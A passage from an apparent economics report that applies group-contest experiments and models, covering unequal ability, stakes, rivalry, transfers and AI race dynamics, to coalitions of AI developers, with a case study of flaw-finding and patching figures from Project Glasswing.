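Stronger members also gave more than predicted, and the excess was similar for everyone, at roughly 9 or 10 units per person. A similar excess from every player moves the odds towards even. If every player had given exactly 9.5 units more than predicted, the unequal pairs' chances of winning would have been 52%, 52% and 57% in the three arrangements. The last two figures are close to the observed results. A uniform excess can therefore explain most of the shortfall when prize shares differed, but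 not why unequal ability did not help at all.

Participants could earn points by guessing what their own pair and the opposing pair would contribute, and their guesses were off by about 1 unit on average. Misjudging the others therefore does not explain why people gave too much. If the other three players gave their average amounts, the most profitable effort for a member of an equal pair facing opponents of unequal ability was about 1 unit, but members in that position gave 18.6.

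The overspending has several possible explanations. Ma and Trevisan find that it shrinks with experience, which suggests that people overspend by mistake. Someone whose best choice is to give nothing can only err by giving too much. In two of their three arrangements, people who liked risk also overspent more. Sheremeta adds that people may enjoy winning for its own sake, treat the points they start with as free money, or identify with their group. In one of his contests, the predicted group effort was 15 if members were self-interested and 30 if they cared about the group's total earnings. Actual effort was 40.5, so even complete loyalty to the group would not explain all of the overspending.

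### Able members who only match their teammates

Unequal ability also did not help in a larger experiment with a different design. In *Not all Group Members are created Equal*, Fallucchi, Fatas and colleagues (2021) put 258 people in Siena into groups of three, which kept the same members and opponents for 45 rounds. Every token of effort cost the same, but it counted once, twice or three times towards the group's impact, depending on the member's ability. Equal groups had abilities of 2, 2 and 2, and mixed groups had 1, 2 and 3.

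When costs are linear, theory predicts that only the most able member of a mixed group will contribute, and that a mixed group will beat an equal one 60% of the time. In the experiment, mixed groups won about half the time, and the most able member supplied only 37% of the group's tokens, compared with 33% from the middle member and 30% from the least able. Equal groups also spent more per round against a mixed group (98 tokens) than against another equal group (67 tokens), although theory predicts about 25 in both cases.

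Fallucchi and colleagues explain the even split by a norm of fairness. Because a token costs everyone the same, teammates earn the same only if they spend equal amounts. In their model, a member feels some discomfort at giving less than the average teammate. The most able member still makes all of the team's contributions if this discomfort is mild, but all three members give the same amount if it is strong.

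The costs in the Edinburgh experiment fit this explanation, although the experiment was not designed to test for such a norm. In pairs with unequal ability, the more able member gave nearly three times the effort but bore almost the same cost as their partner (175 points against 160). When one member had three times the other's share of the prize, they bore 2.7 times the cost. People seem to have split the cost equally when their shares of the prize were equal, and roughly in proportion to those shares when they were not. The pattern is weaker in the combined arrangement, where the member with three times the share bore only 2.1 times the cost.

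A group wastes ability when its members match each other's sacrifices. When two mixed groups faced each other in Siena, each spent about 80 tokens per round, though its most able member could have produced the same impact alone with 53. A coalition of developers could lose efficiency in the same way if its most capable member based its contribution on what the others gave up.

### Concentrated stakes under three rules

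Sheremeta varied members' stakes rather than their ability, and also varied how their efforts combined. His 108 students at Purdue University played in groups of three. Effort costs were linear, and groups and roles changed every round. In the unequal matches, members' stakes were 90, 15 and 15 in one group and 60, 30 and 30 in the other. Both groups' stakes totalled 120, so the comparison isolates the effect of concentrating more of that total in one member.

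| How efforts combine | Predicted wins for the 90, 15, 15 group | Its observed share of total impact | Its observed wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 60% | 48% | 41% |
| Best shot | 60% | 58% | 56% |
| Weakest link | 33% | 45% | 42% |

When a group's effort was the sum of its members' efforts, the more concentrated group won only about 41% of contests, contrary to the prediction. Bad luck probably explains part of this, because a lottery chose the winner, there were only 180 such contests under each rule, and the average efforts imply a win rate of about 48%. But the concentrated group also put in less effort than its rival, when it was predicted to put in 50% more.

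The individual efforts show why. Members with stakes of 15, 30, 60 and 90 gave 7.2, 12.0, 19.1 and 25.0. A sixfold increase in stake raised effort only about three and a half times, so the extra effort from the member with the larger stake didn't make up for the effort lost from the two members with smaller stakes. If costs were linear, the opposite should have happened, with only the highest stake counting. These people behaved roughly as self-interested members would if α were 2.4, which is on the side of the threshold where inequality hurts.

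In the Edinburgh experiment, unlike the other, effort rose faster at higher stakes: members with 25%, 50% and 75% of the prize gave 10.3, 16.2 and 25.0. The two results conflict on whether concentrating stakes helps a group whose members' efforts are added together. The experiments differ in group size, in the cost curve and in whether people kept their roles, and neither can show which difference explains the conflict. On this evidence, I do not expect a large benefit from concentrating stakes in an additive task, even when costs are close to linear.

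Theoretical predictions were more accurate under the other rules. In best-shot contests between two groups whose members had stakes of 60, 30 and 30, the member with the highest stake gave 15.2 (the prediction was 15), and the others gave nothing 72% of the time. People seem to have used the difference in stakes to work out who should contribute. Under the weakest-link rule, members gave between 7.0 and 7.7, close to the 7.5 they would give in the equilibrium that is best for the group. But the smallest effort in each group averaged only 4.8, so about a third of all effort was wasted because it exceeded the group's minimum.

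### Sorting people into groups

An organiser who can't change people's abilities may still be able to choose who works with whom. In *Optimal sorting in group contests with complementarities*, Brookins, Lightle and Ryvkin (2015) work out which grouping gives the most total output across both sides. When costs are moderately steep, the groups should be evenly matched if complementarity is weak and as uneven as possible if it is strong. When costs are steeper, uneven groups can be best at every level of complementarity, or the best grouping can switch back and forth between even and uneven as complementarity rises.

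Brookins, Lightle and Ryvkin also tested the case of additive efforts, in *An experimental study of sorting in group contests* (2015). They used four types of player, from A, with the lowest cost of effort, to D, with the highest. They compared balanced contests (A and D against B and C) with unbalanced ones (A and B against C and D). All types overspent, including the outmatched C and D, but total effort was higher in the balanced contests, as predicted.

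The prediction that unbalanced contests would produce more output failed when teammates' efforts were complements. Brookins, Lightle and Ryvkin (2018), in *Sorting and communication in weak-link group contests*, found no effect of sorting when teammates could not communicate. When they could, balanced contests produced 33% more output than unbalanced ones. Higher total output benefits an employer who gains from both teams' work, but a coalition that only wants to beat an attacker has no reason to want a close contest.

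### From students to a few firms

Members with more ability or more at stake contributed more than their partners in all three Edinburgh arrangements, as predicted, and giving the abler member the larger stake helped the group. The prediction that small members contribute nothing held only in part, under the best-shot rule. Groups with unequal ability did not show the predicted advantage over equal groups in either experiment that compared the two. A coalition with one outstanding developer may therefore be no stronger than a coalition of equals with the same average ability, unless that developer also has the most to lose.

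These experiments contain no evidence about companies, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to them. In Edinburgh, winning a round was worth £1.33 to each member of an equal pair, and only if that round was among the five that the experimenters paid for. A company with billions at stake has more reason to calculate what to spend, and its managers must justify the expense to shareholders. It may therefore overspend less than a student does, which would make the predicted effects of inequality clearer. But managers may enjoy winning too, and overspend for that reason.

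Ma and Trevisan reshuffled the pairs every round to stop partners from building up cooperation. This cleanly tests a model in which members choose once, but the few AI developers in a coalition deal with each other for years and remember who did little. The fixed groups in Siena are closer to the developers' situation. Group members could see what each teammate had given, and they tended to give more after their teammates had. The most able members still didn't take over the work, so repeated dealings do not seem enough to make a group use its abilities well.

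Unlike firms, members of those groups could not talk to one another or pay the most capable member to do more. They also knew more about one another than firms do, because the experimenters told everyone the makeup of the groups.

All of these contests had human opponents trying to win the same prize, so they provide little evidence about unsolved technical problems. The experiments that compared equal groups with unequal ones, or concentrated stakes with more even ones, used an α of 1 or 1.2. None used a cost curve above the threshold, where equality should help, so the prediction that matters most for lending scarce security engineers is still untested.

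## Coalition members who are also rivals, and payments between them

AI developers sell to many of the same customers, so, unlike in the contests so far, a member usually loses something when its partner also escapes harm. If an attack crippled B, some of B's customers would move to A, so a defence that saves both firms is worth a little less to A than it would be if they were not rivals.

To model rivalry, let δ be the amount a member loses for each unit its partner gains from success. A's net stake is then y_A − δ·y_B, and B's is y_B − δ·y_A. With the original stakes of 3 and 1 and δ = 0.2, A's stake falls by 7%, from 3 to 2.8, and B's falls by 60%, from 1 to 0.4. If the members' efforts add together, α = 2 and the attacker still gains 4 from winning, the chance of success falls only from 50% to 47%, but B's share of the effort halves, from 25% to 12.5%. If δ exceeds a third, B's stake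 is negative and B would prefer the defence to fail.

### Fighting over the spoils

Partners may also fight over what they win together. *Group Contests with Internal Conflict and Power Asymmetry* (Choi, Chowdhury and Kim, 2014) adds such a fight to a contest between two groups of two members.

1. The groups compete for a prize, and Tullock's lottery decides which group wins.
2. Each member chooses an outward effort, which helps its group win, and an inward effort, which enlarges its own part of the prize. Every unit of either costs 1.
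3. The more powerful member, A, receives z_A^m/(z_A^m + b·z_B^m) of the prize. Here z is inward effort, b runs from 0 (A has all the power) to 1 (equal power), and m sets how strongly inward effort pays.

In equilibrium, both members of a group put the same effort into the internal fight, whatever the balance of power between them. These efforts cancel out, so A receives 1/(1 + b) of the prize, which is three-quarters when b is a third. Both members foresee this split, so it determines how much each stands to gain from winning the outward contest.

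The group with more unequal power is then more likely to win if γ is above 0.5, and less likely if γ is below 0.5. This is the earlier threshold, α = 2γ, with α = 1. Suppose a pair that will split a prize of 8 into 6 and 2 competes against a pair that will split it equally. The unequal pair wins 60% of the time if efforts add up, 50% at γ = 0.5 and 33% under the weakest-link rule. With m = 0.4, the equal pair spends 20% of its expected prize on infighting and the unequal pair 15%. So the group with more infighting can also be more likely to beat the other group, as the equal pair is when γ is below 0.5.

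This works only if the infighting is fairly mild. With m = 1 and the weakest-link rule, the weaker member of the unequal pair would expect to lose 0.28 overall and would do better to give nothing. If all four members had equal power, they would together spend as much as the prize was worth.

More power doesn't always bring a higher payoff. When efforts add up and both groups have the same balance of power, A does all the outward work. It then ends up better off than B only if it captures more than two-thirds of the prize. Under the weakest-link rule, A always does at least as well as B.

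Choi and colleagues suggest that a dominant leader suits military alliances, where members' efforts are closer to substitutes, and that partners should be of similar strength in business alliances that combine one firm's manufacturing with another's distribution. They give these as illustrations and do not test them. For AI developers, the model fits best where success creates something new to divide, such as the market for a jointly built security tool. Ordinary competition for customers continues whether or not the coalition succeeds, so δ describes it better.

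### When a member prefers failure

Baik and Lee work out when a member with a negative stake will sabotage its group and when it will stay out. In their model, two groups compete, and each contains some members who want it to win and others who want it to lose. Efforts add up, and every unit costs 1. One unit of sabotage cancels σ units of helpful effort.

A saboteur will either cancel its group's whole effort or do nothing, because in the lottery each further unit of sabotage lowers the group's odds by more than the one before. Suppose the keenest supporter in each group has a stake of 6 and contributes 1.5, so each group wins half the time. A member who would lose 2 if its group won expects to lose 1. Cancelling the group's whole effort would take 1.5/σ of its own effort, so sabotage is worthwhile only if σ is above 1.5.

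If the worst-affected member of each group would lose 2 and σ is 6 or more, the supporters give up and the two groups compete to lose. When σ is between 1.5 and 6, no set of definite choices is stable, because the supporter would stop working if it expected sabotage, and the saboteur would then have nothing to cancel.

The same reasoning applies to the coalition of A and B. With δ = 0.5, A's net stake is 2.5 and B's is −0.5. If costs are linear and the attacker stands to gain 4, A works alone and succeeds 38% of the time. B will undo A's work only if σ is above about 3.1. A σ this high is plausible in computer security, where doing harm often takes much less effort than helping. For example, a team may spend weeks finding a flaw whose details a member could leak in minutes.

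A could remove B's motive by promising to pay it 0.5 if the defence succeeds. The promise would cut A's own stake to 2 and its expected payoff from 0.37 to 0.22, which is still better than seeing all its effort cancelled. (Baik and Lee assume that everyone knows everyone's stake. A real developer could exaggerate its losses to get a larger payment.)

### Safety as lost speed

Delaying a release or testing an AI model for longer is also a contribution, and models of AI races quantify what a developer gives up by making it. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) presents an early race model in which developers either follow safety precautions or skip them. Precautions slightly reduce a developer's payoff in every round, and a developer that skips them moves faster by a factor of s.

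The lost speed matters far more than the direct cost. In one setting, developers race over 100 rounds for a prize of 10,000, precautions cost 1 per round, and the speed advantage of recklessness, s, can be 1.5. Two careful developers finish together and split the prize, so each gets 50 per round. A careful developer that faces a reckless one pays the same 1 per round and loses the whole prize. At this speed advantage, when the chance of disaster is between 33% and 78%, everyone would do better if all were careful, but reckless behaviour spreads.

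"Heterogeneous" in the title means that developers differ in how many rivals they have. When a few developers compete with very many others and most compete with only a few, careful behaviour spreads more widely than when everyone has the same number of rivals. The developers don't differ in resources, so the result gives little guidance on unequal contributions. The model also leaves out the common danger that would bring a coalition together, because a disaster hurts only the developers who took the risk.

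In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), each player decides how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more competitive, but the loosest restrictions chosen by any player determine the chance of a catastrophe that hits everybody. Nobody gains by being more careful than the most reckless rival, so all players choose the same level. That level depends only on the player that most values winning relative to avoiding catastrophe. A payment meant to buy restraint would therefore have to go to that player, since paying anyone else would not change the risk.

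In Polborn's model, a player can have less incentive to loosen restrictions when there are five rivals than when there are two. For a player that values winning at a tenth of what it would lose in a catastrophe, the incentive is about a third lower, because one player's small advantage is less likely to decide the winner.

A 2026 working paper by Polborn, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Wioletta Dziuda reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of firms. It finds that as more firms enter the race, they put a larger share of their resources into speed and a smaller share into safety, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. The results probably differ because the only downside of restrictions in the 2025 model is lost competitive strength, while firms in the 2026 model must divide limited resources between speed and safety.

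The newer study also finds that extra resources can improve safety when there are few competitors, because a firm with more computing power may spend some of it on safety as well as speed. A developer that gives computing power to another could therefore make a race between two or three firms safer but a crowded race more dangerous, though the finding is about resources in general, not gifts between rivals.

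Rivals also respond differently to restraint than partners do to the efforts in earlier sections. When efforts add up, partners give less if one member gives more. But in the race studied by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, if a firm can credibly commit to going slower, its competitors slow down too, and all of them may end up better off.

### When a strong member gains by paying a weak one

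Cubel and Sanchez-Pages find that the richer members of a threatened group would voluntarily give some of their income to the poorer ones if members' efforts are complementary enough or if the burden of effort rises steeply enough. When efforts are close to substitutes and the burden rises nearly in proportion to effort, the group would be stronger if poorer members gave income to richer ones. But poorer members have little reason to do so because they have little to gain from victory.

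A gift leaves the donor with less to keep after a victory, but it makes victory more likely because the recipient now has more to defend. The donor gains only if the second effect outweighs the first. Suppose A has a stake of 7.5, B has 0.5, and the attacker stands to win all 8. The table uses the rescaled impact function to show what happens if A gives B 1 unit of its stake.

| How efforts combine | Chance of success, before and after | A's payoff, before and after |
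|---|---|---|
| Strong complements (γ = −1, α = 1.5) | 28%, 39% | 1.84, 2.14 |
| Sum with steep costs (γ = 1, α = 3) | 53%, 55% | 3.50, 3.20 |

In the first row B's weak motive was holding A back, and A gains from giving away 13% of what it owned. The gain soon runs out, since any gift lowers A's payoff if A and B start with 6 and 2. In the second row the gift makes the coalition slightly stronger, as the threshold α = 2γ implies, but A gets back less than it gave. A would gain from a gift here only if B had less than about 4% of the total. So there may be no one willing to make a transfer that would help the coalition.

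Because income in this model is a stake, A could make such a gift by giving B a share of revenue from a product that both firms protect. Cash that B keeps whatever happens would not work, because it would not increase B's stake.

### Two fronts and one adversary

A donor can also gain by changing where the attacker strikes. Shah and Marden study this in a General Lotto game, in which two sides spread fixed budgets over many contests and the higher bid wins each one. Neither side knows the other's bids, and each needs to stay within its budget only on average. On average, the side with the smaller budget wins a share of the total value equal to half the ratio of its budget to its opponent's. For example, with a budget of 0.4 against 1, it wins 20%.

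*Alliance Mechanisms in General Lotto Games* (Shah and Marden, 2026) models two players who defend separate sets of contests against one adversary. In its main example, player A has a budget of 1.6 and defends contests worth 10, while player B has a budget of 0.4 and defends contests worth 12. The adversary has a budget of 1, sees any gift between the players, and then divides its budget between the two sets of contests.

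| A's gift to B | Adversary's budget against B | Adversary's budget against A | B's payoff | A's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.12 | 2.74 | 9.61 |
| 0.20 | 1.00 | 0 | 3.60 | 10.00 |
| 0.68 | 1.00 | 0 | 6.44 | 10.00 |
| 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 11.50 | 4.95 |

A raises both its own payoff and B's by giving B an eighth of its budget. The adversary already outspends B, so each further unit it sends against B gains it less than the last. The gift strengthens B, which leaves the adversary more to win by outspending B and so makes those further units more productive. The gift also weakens A, but by a smaller proportion. The adversary responds by moving everything against B, leaving A unopposed. B is still better off than before because its budget has risen by half.

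A could give as much as 0.68 without losing anything. At about 0.69, the adversary finds both fronts equally attractive, and just beyond that it turns on A, whose payoff falls by half. The players' combined payoff is also highest at about 0.69, at 16.5 compared with 12.35 without a gift. A donor that aims for the best joint result therefore risks a serious loss if it gives slightly too much.

Hakobyan, Shah and Marden (2026), in *Forming Alliances in the Fog of War*, give the exact conditions for a gift that helps both players, building on results that Kovenock and Roberson published in 2012. The gift must come from the player with more budget per unit of value. If X stands for a player's budget, v for the value it defends and Z for the adversary's budget, a moderately strong adversary leaves room for such a gift when

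(X_A + X_B)/Z > 2·√(v_A·X_B/(v_B·X_A))

In the example, the right side is 0.91, so a gift can help both A and B only if the adversary's budget is below about 2.19. The budget must also exceed 0.88, because a weaker adversary would already be attacking only B, and A would have nothing to gain.

Real players would have to estimate these budgets. A and B can find a gift that is certain to help both if they know the adversary's budget to within about 12%, or each other's to within about 30%, according to formulas from Hakobyan and colleagues. In some other games the estimates can be much less accurate, and for any error below 100%, there are games in which such a gift exists.

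Players can also transfer contests, with one leaving some to the other. If B hands A contests worth 1, B's payoff rises from 2.74 to 2.75 and A's from 9.61 to 10.31. Shah and Marden prove that the best transfer of budgets and the best transfer of contests always produce the same combined payoff. Either kind of transfer alone benefits both players only in some games, but combining them does so in almost all. For developers, transferring a contest would mean leaving a market or a product to a rival, which competition law may forbid.

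Rivalry makes A less willing to give to B. Without rivalry, the gift of 0.20 raises A's payoff by 0.39 and B's by 0.86. If rivalry makes A lose more than about 45% of whatever B gains, A will not give, even though the gift diverts every attack away from A.

The diversion works only if the adversary can see the gift and the two players have separate things to protect. If both firms hold the same model weights, A gains nothing when a thief targets B instead. An unsolved technical problem can't be diverted.

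### Will the recipient simply do less?

B might take the gift and spend less of its own money on defence. This can't happen in the Lotto game, where budgets have no other use. If B could withdraw 0.20 of its own money after receiving 0.20 from A, it would still have 0.4 for defence, and A's payoff would fall from 9.61 to 9.36. A gains from the gift as long as B's defence spending rises by at least 37% of the amount given.

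A 1986 theorem by the economists Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian makes the objection more general. It applies to people who divide their incomes between private spending and a common good, where only the sum of contributions matters. Moving income from one contributor to another changes neither that sum nor anyone's private spending, provided that no donor gives away more than it was contributing. The donor cuts its contribution by the amount of the gift, and the recipient raises its own by the same amount.

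The first row of the next table illustrates the theorem. Each member's payoff is its private spending multiplied by the amount of the common good, and the donor gives the recipient 1 unit of income. The other rows change one condition at a time.

| Case | Incomes before the gift | Common good, before and after | Donor's payoff, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both contribute and efforts add up | 10 and 8 | 6, 6 | 36, 36 |
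| The recipient was contributing nothing | 10 and 2 | 5, 4.5 | 25, 20.25 |
| The recipient's contributions count double | 10 and 8 | 8.67, 9 | 75.1, 81 |
| Weakest link | 10 and 4 | 2, 2.5 | 16, 16.25 |

A recipient that was contributing nothing keeps the whole gift, and the common good shrinks because the donor, now poorer, contributes less. A large developer that sends money to token members to draw them into a pooled fund may therefore shrink the fund. A gift increases the common good instead if the recipient is better at the work, since it achieves more with each unit of income. The same is true under the weakest-link rule, where the poorer member's contribution was limiting what the whole group could achieve. Cubel and Sanchez-Pages credit this last exception to two papers from the early 1990s, one by Vicary and one by Cornes.

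The theorem is about people who contribute more as they grow richer. In the contest model used here, B's effort does not depend on its wealth, so an unrestricted payment would not change that effort, even if B were already contributing. The contest model is probably the closer fit for large companies with easy access to capital, because they can already fund any security work they consider worthwhile.

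A payment to such a firm has to change its stake, make its work cheaper or depend on what it does. Credits that a partner can use only to search for flaws, like those in Project Glasswing, make one kind of work cheaper. But the partner can still move its own security engineers to other projects and, if it is a rival, could use them to develop a competing product faster. The donor could instead pay for each flaw the partner repairs beyond its usual number, but this would require records of past repairs, which a competitor may not want to share.

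## Project Glasswing: one developer supplies the model, many partners fix the software

Project Glasswing is a programme in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lets other organisations use one of its most capable models to look for security flaws in their software. It began on 7 April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was withholding from the public because attackers could also use it to find flaws.

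Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Google also competes with Anthropic in AI models. Over 40 other organisations received access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. About 150 more organisations joined in June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

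Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by late May, but Anthropic gave no total for how many they had fixed. It publishes more about a second effort, its own scans of open-source projects. On 2 November, its dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) showed 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Maintainers, the people who look after a project's code, had received 5,087 reports and patched 629 flaws.

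Most of these figures come from Anthropic, the coalition's leading contributor, which also sells security products. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objects that Anthropic withholds the details and asks the public to trust it. Anthropic says that describing a flaw before users have a fix would help attackers. It does publish a digital fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report. Outsiders can later use the fingerprint to check what Anthropic had found, but not whether the flaw mattered.

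An outside count by Patrick Garrity, whose employer sells data on software flaws, found only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, about a third of the dashboard's figure (VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). His earlier analysis, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), shows a similar gap. The calculations below use the dashboard's figures.

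### Who gives what

Other developers have contributed through their own programmes. OpenAI launched Daybreak in May in response to Glasswing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs*. In June, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others founded Akrites, which coordinates repairs to open-source software. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced that Akrites members would supply engineers and funding, but gave no amounts.

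| Contributor | Model access | Money | Staff time | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Up to $100 million in credits, plus $35 million from August | $4 million in donations | Undisclosed | No separate count |
| Glasswing partners | None recorded | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | No total |
| Six outside security firms | None recorded | Payment terms undisclosed | 6,376 findings reviewed, hours undisclosed | None recorded |
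| Open-source maintainers | None recorded | None recorded | Undisclosed | 629 |
| OpenAI, through Daybreak | $1 billion in subsidised access and support | $17 million in credits and direct support, split undisclosed | Undisclosed | 661 drafted, 458 accepted |
| Akrites members | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Engineers promised, number undisclosed | No count |

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes the extra $35 million for organisations that help secure open-source projects. OpenAI's much larger sum is for utilities, local governments, small banks, open-source maintainers and others with few security staff. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) sets a target of using it within six months. The DropTimes' *OpenAI Includes Open-Source Maintainers in $1 Billion Daybreak Access Commitment* (2026) notes that OpenAI's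 sum is subsidised access rather than a grant fund.

Credits usually cost the giver less than their face value. Anthropic charged Glasswing participants $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) that Mythos Preview processed as input and $125 per million that it generated. Such prices normally include a contribution to training costs and a profit, but the extra cost of serving a partner is mainly computing power. If that extra cost were 30% of the price, a figure assumed here for illustration, $100 million in credits would cost Anthropic $30 million, or less if partners left some credits unused.

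The real cost would be closer to the face value if Anthropic had no spare capacity. But the programme may bring in business. The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries* points out that Anthropic already sells Claude Security, which scans code for flaws, and so sells protection against the kind of model Glasswing has publicised.

A Gini coefficient calculated from the disclosed dollars would be misleading because it would count every undisclosed contribution as zero. With $104 million from Anthropic and nothing from the other eleven launch organisations, the coefficient would be 0.92, the highest possible for a group of twelve. If each of the other eleven had spent $5 million on staff, it would fall to 0.57. If the credits also cost Anthropic only a fifth of their face value, it would fall to 0.22. Both assumptions are invented to illustrate how much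 the missing data could change the result.

The same problem affects a simple cash fund. In March, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security from Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. In a statement the foundation published, AWS put its new contribution at $2.5 million. If that was part of the total and the other amounts are unknown, the Gini could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.80. The number of givers is also debatable, since GitHub belongs to Microsoft and Google DeepMind to Google.

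### Do unpaid maintainers hold up the repairs?

The open-source figures allow a rough test of the earlier claim that finding and patching flaws are strong complements. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the May counts of reports and patches from the dashboard.

| | 22 May | 2 November | Average added per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 | 638 |
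| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 149 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 23 |

Garrity's September analysis gives 26,153 possible flaws and 421 patches, so Anthropic's models were finding flaws at least five times as fast in the autumn as in the summer. Maintainers continued to patch between 20 and 27 a week. A matching rise in patches would have been evidence against strong complementarity. The test is imperfect because many of the new findings had not yet reached maintainers, who also need time to respond.

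The longest queue forms before maintainers are involved. According to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Anthropic had reported only 13% of the possible flaws by November, and had said publicly in October that it was short of people to check the rest. It has tried to shorten this queue by sending 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside check.

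But faster checking would achieve little if maintainers could not keep up, and they already had 4,458 reported flaws without a known patch. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and by May some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down. The industry usually allows 90 days before publishing a flaw, but even if all 629 patches were for the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of those after more than five months. (The true share may differ somewhat, because Anthropic later removed duplicate and withdrawn reports from its totals and may have missed some patches.)

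Maintainers may also leave flaws alone because they don't consider them worth fixing. According to Poireault, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, assessed 34 reports from Anthropic and concluded that 19 weren't vulnerabilities. Anthropic says 94.2% of reviewed findings are genuine. The two figures measure different things, because outside firms checked the findings behind Anthropic's figure, and Anthropic counts a bug as genuine even if the maintainer decides not to fix it. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

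Maintainers seem to fix the serious flaws first. By May they had patched 14% of the reported flaws rated high or critical, and about 2% of the rest. Overworked maintainers would do this, but so would maintainers who had enough time and thought most of the lesser flaws unimportant. A better test would be to give some projects more paid hours and compare their repairs with those of similar projects. If the extra hours produced many more patches, labour would be the bottleneck, and if they didn't, the quality of the reports would be a more likely cause of the low patch rate.

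Companies that own their code have fixed flaws faster than open-source projects. Anthropic's business customers used Claude Security to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic explains that open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers, who must also coordinate with whoever reported the flaw. Its comparison can't separate the effects of pay and coordination, and the dashboard doesn't show which maintainers are paid.

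The evidence therefore suggests that human labour limits the number of repairs, though some of that labour comes from paid checkers rather than unpaid maintainers. If finding and patching flaws are complements, an extra hour of a maintainer's time probably helps more than search credits of equal value. Yet Anthropic's announced support for the programme is up to $135 million in credits and $4 million in donations.

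Credits can still help if people use them to write and test fixes. OpenAI takes this approach in Patch the Planet, the part of Daybreak that it runs with the security firm Trail of Bits. By early November, OpenAI's *Daybreak* listed 458 patches that maintainers had accepted across 65 open-source projects. That is about seven per project, double the rate in OpenAI's earlier count of 143 accepted patches across 41 projects. Anthropic's figures work out at 0.9 patches per project.

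This suggests that maintainers can accept more fixes when someone else drafts them, but the two programmes also chose different projects, and OpenAI concentrated on far fewer. Daybreak also depends heavily on one developer, so comparing it with Glasswing isn't a good test of the effect of inequality. To learn whether Anthropic's large contribution helped or hurt Glasswing, we would need a similar coalition with more equal contributions, and none exists.

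### Several searches of the same code

When two developers search the same program for flaws, the work of one can partly replace the work of the other. VulnCheck describes a case in which the security company AISLE found a flaw and provided a fix well before Anthropic reported it. In the September analysis, Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic's report arrived.

In November, VulnCheck also counted more than 1,600 duplicates in Anthropic's ledger. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that Anthropic's own search has found twice. The duplicates therefore don't show how far rival developers' searches overlap, although Garrity took them as a sign that others were finding the same flaws first.

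Curl would be a good place to measure the overlap between the two searches, since both programmes cover it. Suppose Anthropic found 20 flaws in a program, OpenAI found 15, and 3 were on both lists. The searches would have found mostly different flaws, and OpenAI would have found 15% of the flaws that Anthropic found. If the searches were independent, OpenAI would also have found about 15% of all the flaws, so the program would contain about 100. If 14 flaws were on both lists, the searches would be close substitutes. Similar models may tend to find the same easy flaws, which would make the estimate of remaining flaws too low.

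A second search can also make the coalition less effective, because maintainers have to spend time reading each duplicate report. The impact function used so far cannot represent this because it assumes that extra effort never does harm. Curl stopped paying for bug reports because it received so many automated submissions, according to Techzine's *Linux Foundation receives $12.5 million for open source security*. Akrites is meant to reduce this burden by giving maintainers one team to deal with.

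After Glasswing began, OpenAI started a rival programme, Daybreak, and later promised a larger sum. It should have contributed less if it had treated Anthropic's search as a perfect substitute for its own and cared only about the common benefit. The searches may overlap too little for OpenAI to gain by free riding, but OpenAI also has private reasons to contribute, since Daybreak brings its models into other companies' security products.

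### One flaw, many users

A flaw in a shared software component can expose every organisation that uses it, including those whose own security is good. Each shared component is therefore a potential weak link. Break-ins through an unpatched component at otherwise well-defended firms would support this claim. If other safeguards usually stopped attackers who exploited such flaws, the claim would be wrong, or at least exaggerated.

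VulnCheck knows of attackers using only 2 of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that it credits Anthropic with finding. This may mean the flaws are less dangerous than Anthropic suggested, or that users installed the fixes in time. The count also leaves out thousands of findings that are still secret, so it is weak evidence against Anthropic's description.

A patch protects only the users who install it, and Anthropic's dashboard doesn't measure how many do. The security chief of JPMorganChase wants Akrites to judge itself by the number of patches installed rather than the number published. Publishing a patch can increase the danger for users who delay installing it, because attackers can study the patch to find the flaw it repairs. The analyst firm Gartner has warned that the time between a patch and an attack has fallen sharply, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly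 share Mythos flaws*.

Installing patches is hardest for some of the organisations that most need them. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said in IT Brew's *Anthropic's Glasswing spreads its wings* that critical-infrastructure providers find it very difficult to repair flaws, and that it is unclear how much Glasswing will help organisations with fewer resources.

### When attackers invest in AI too

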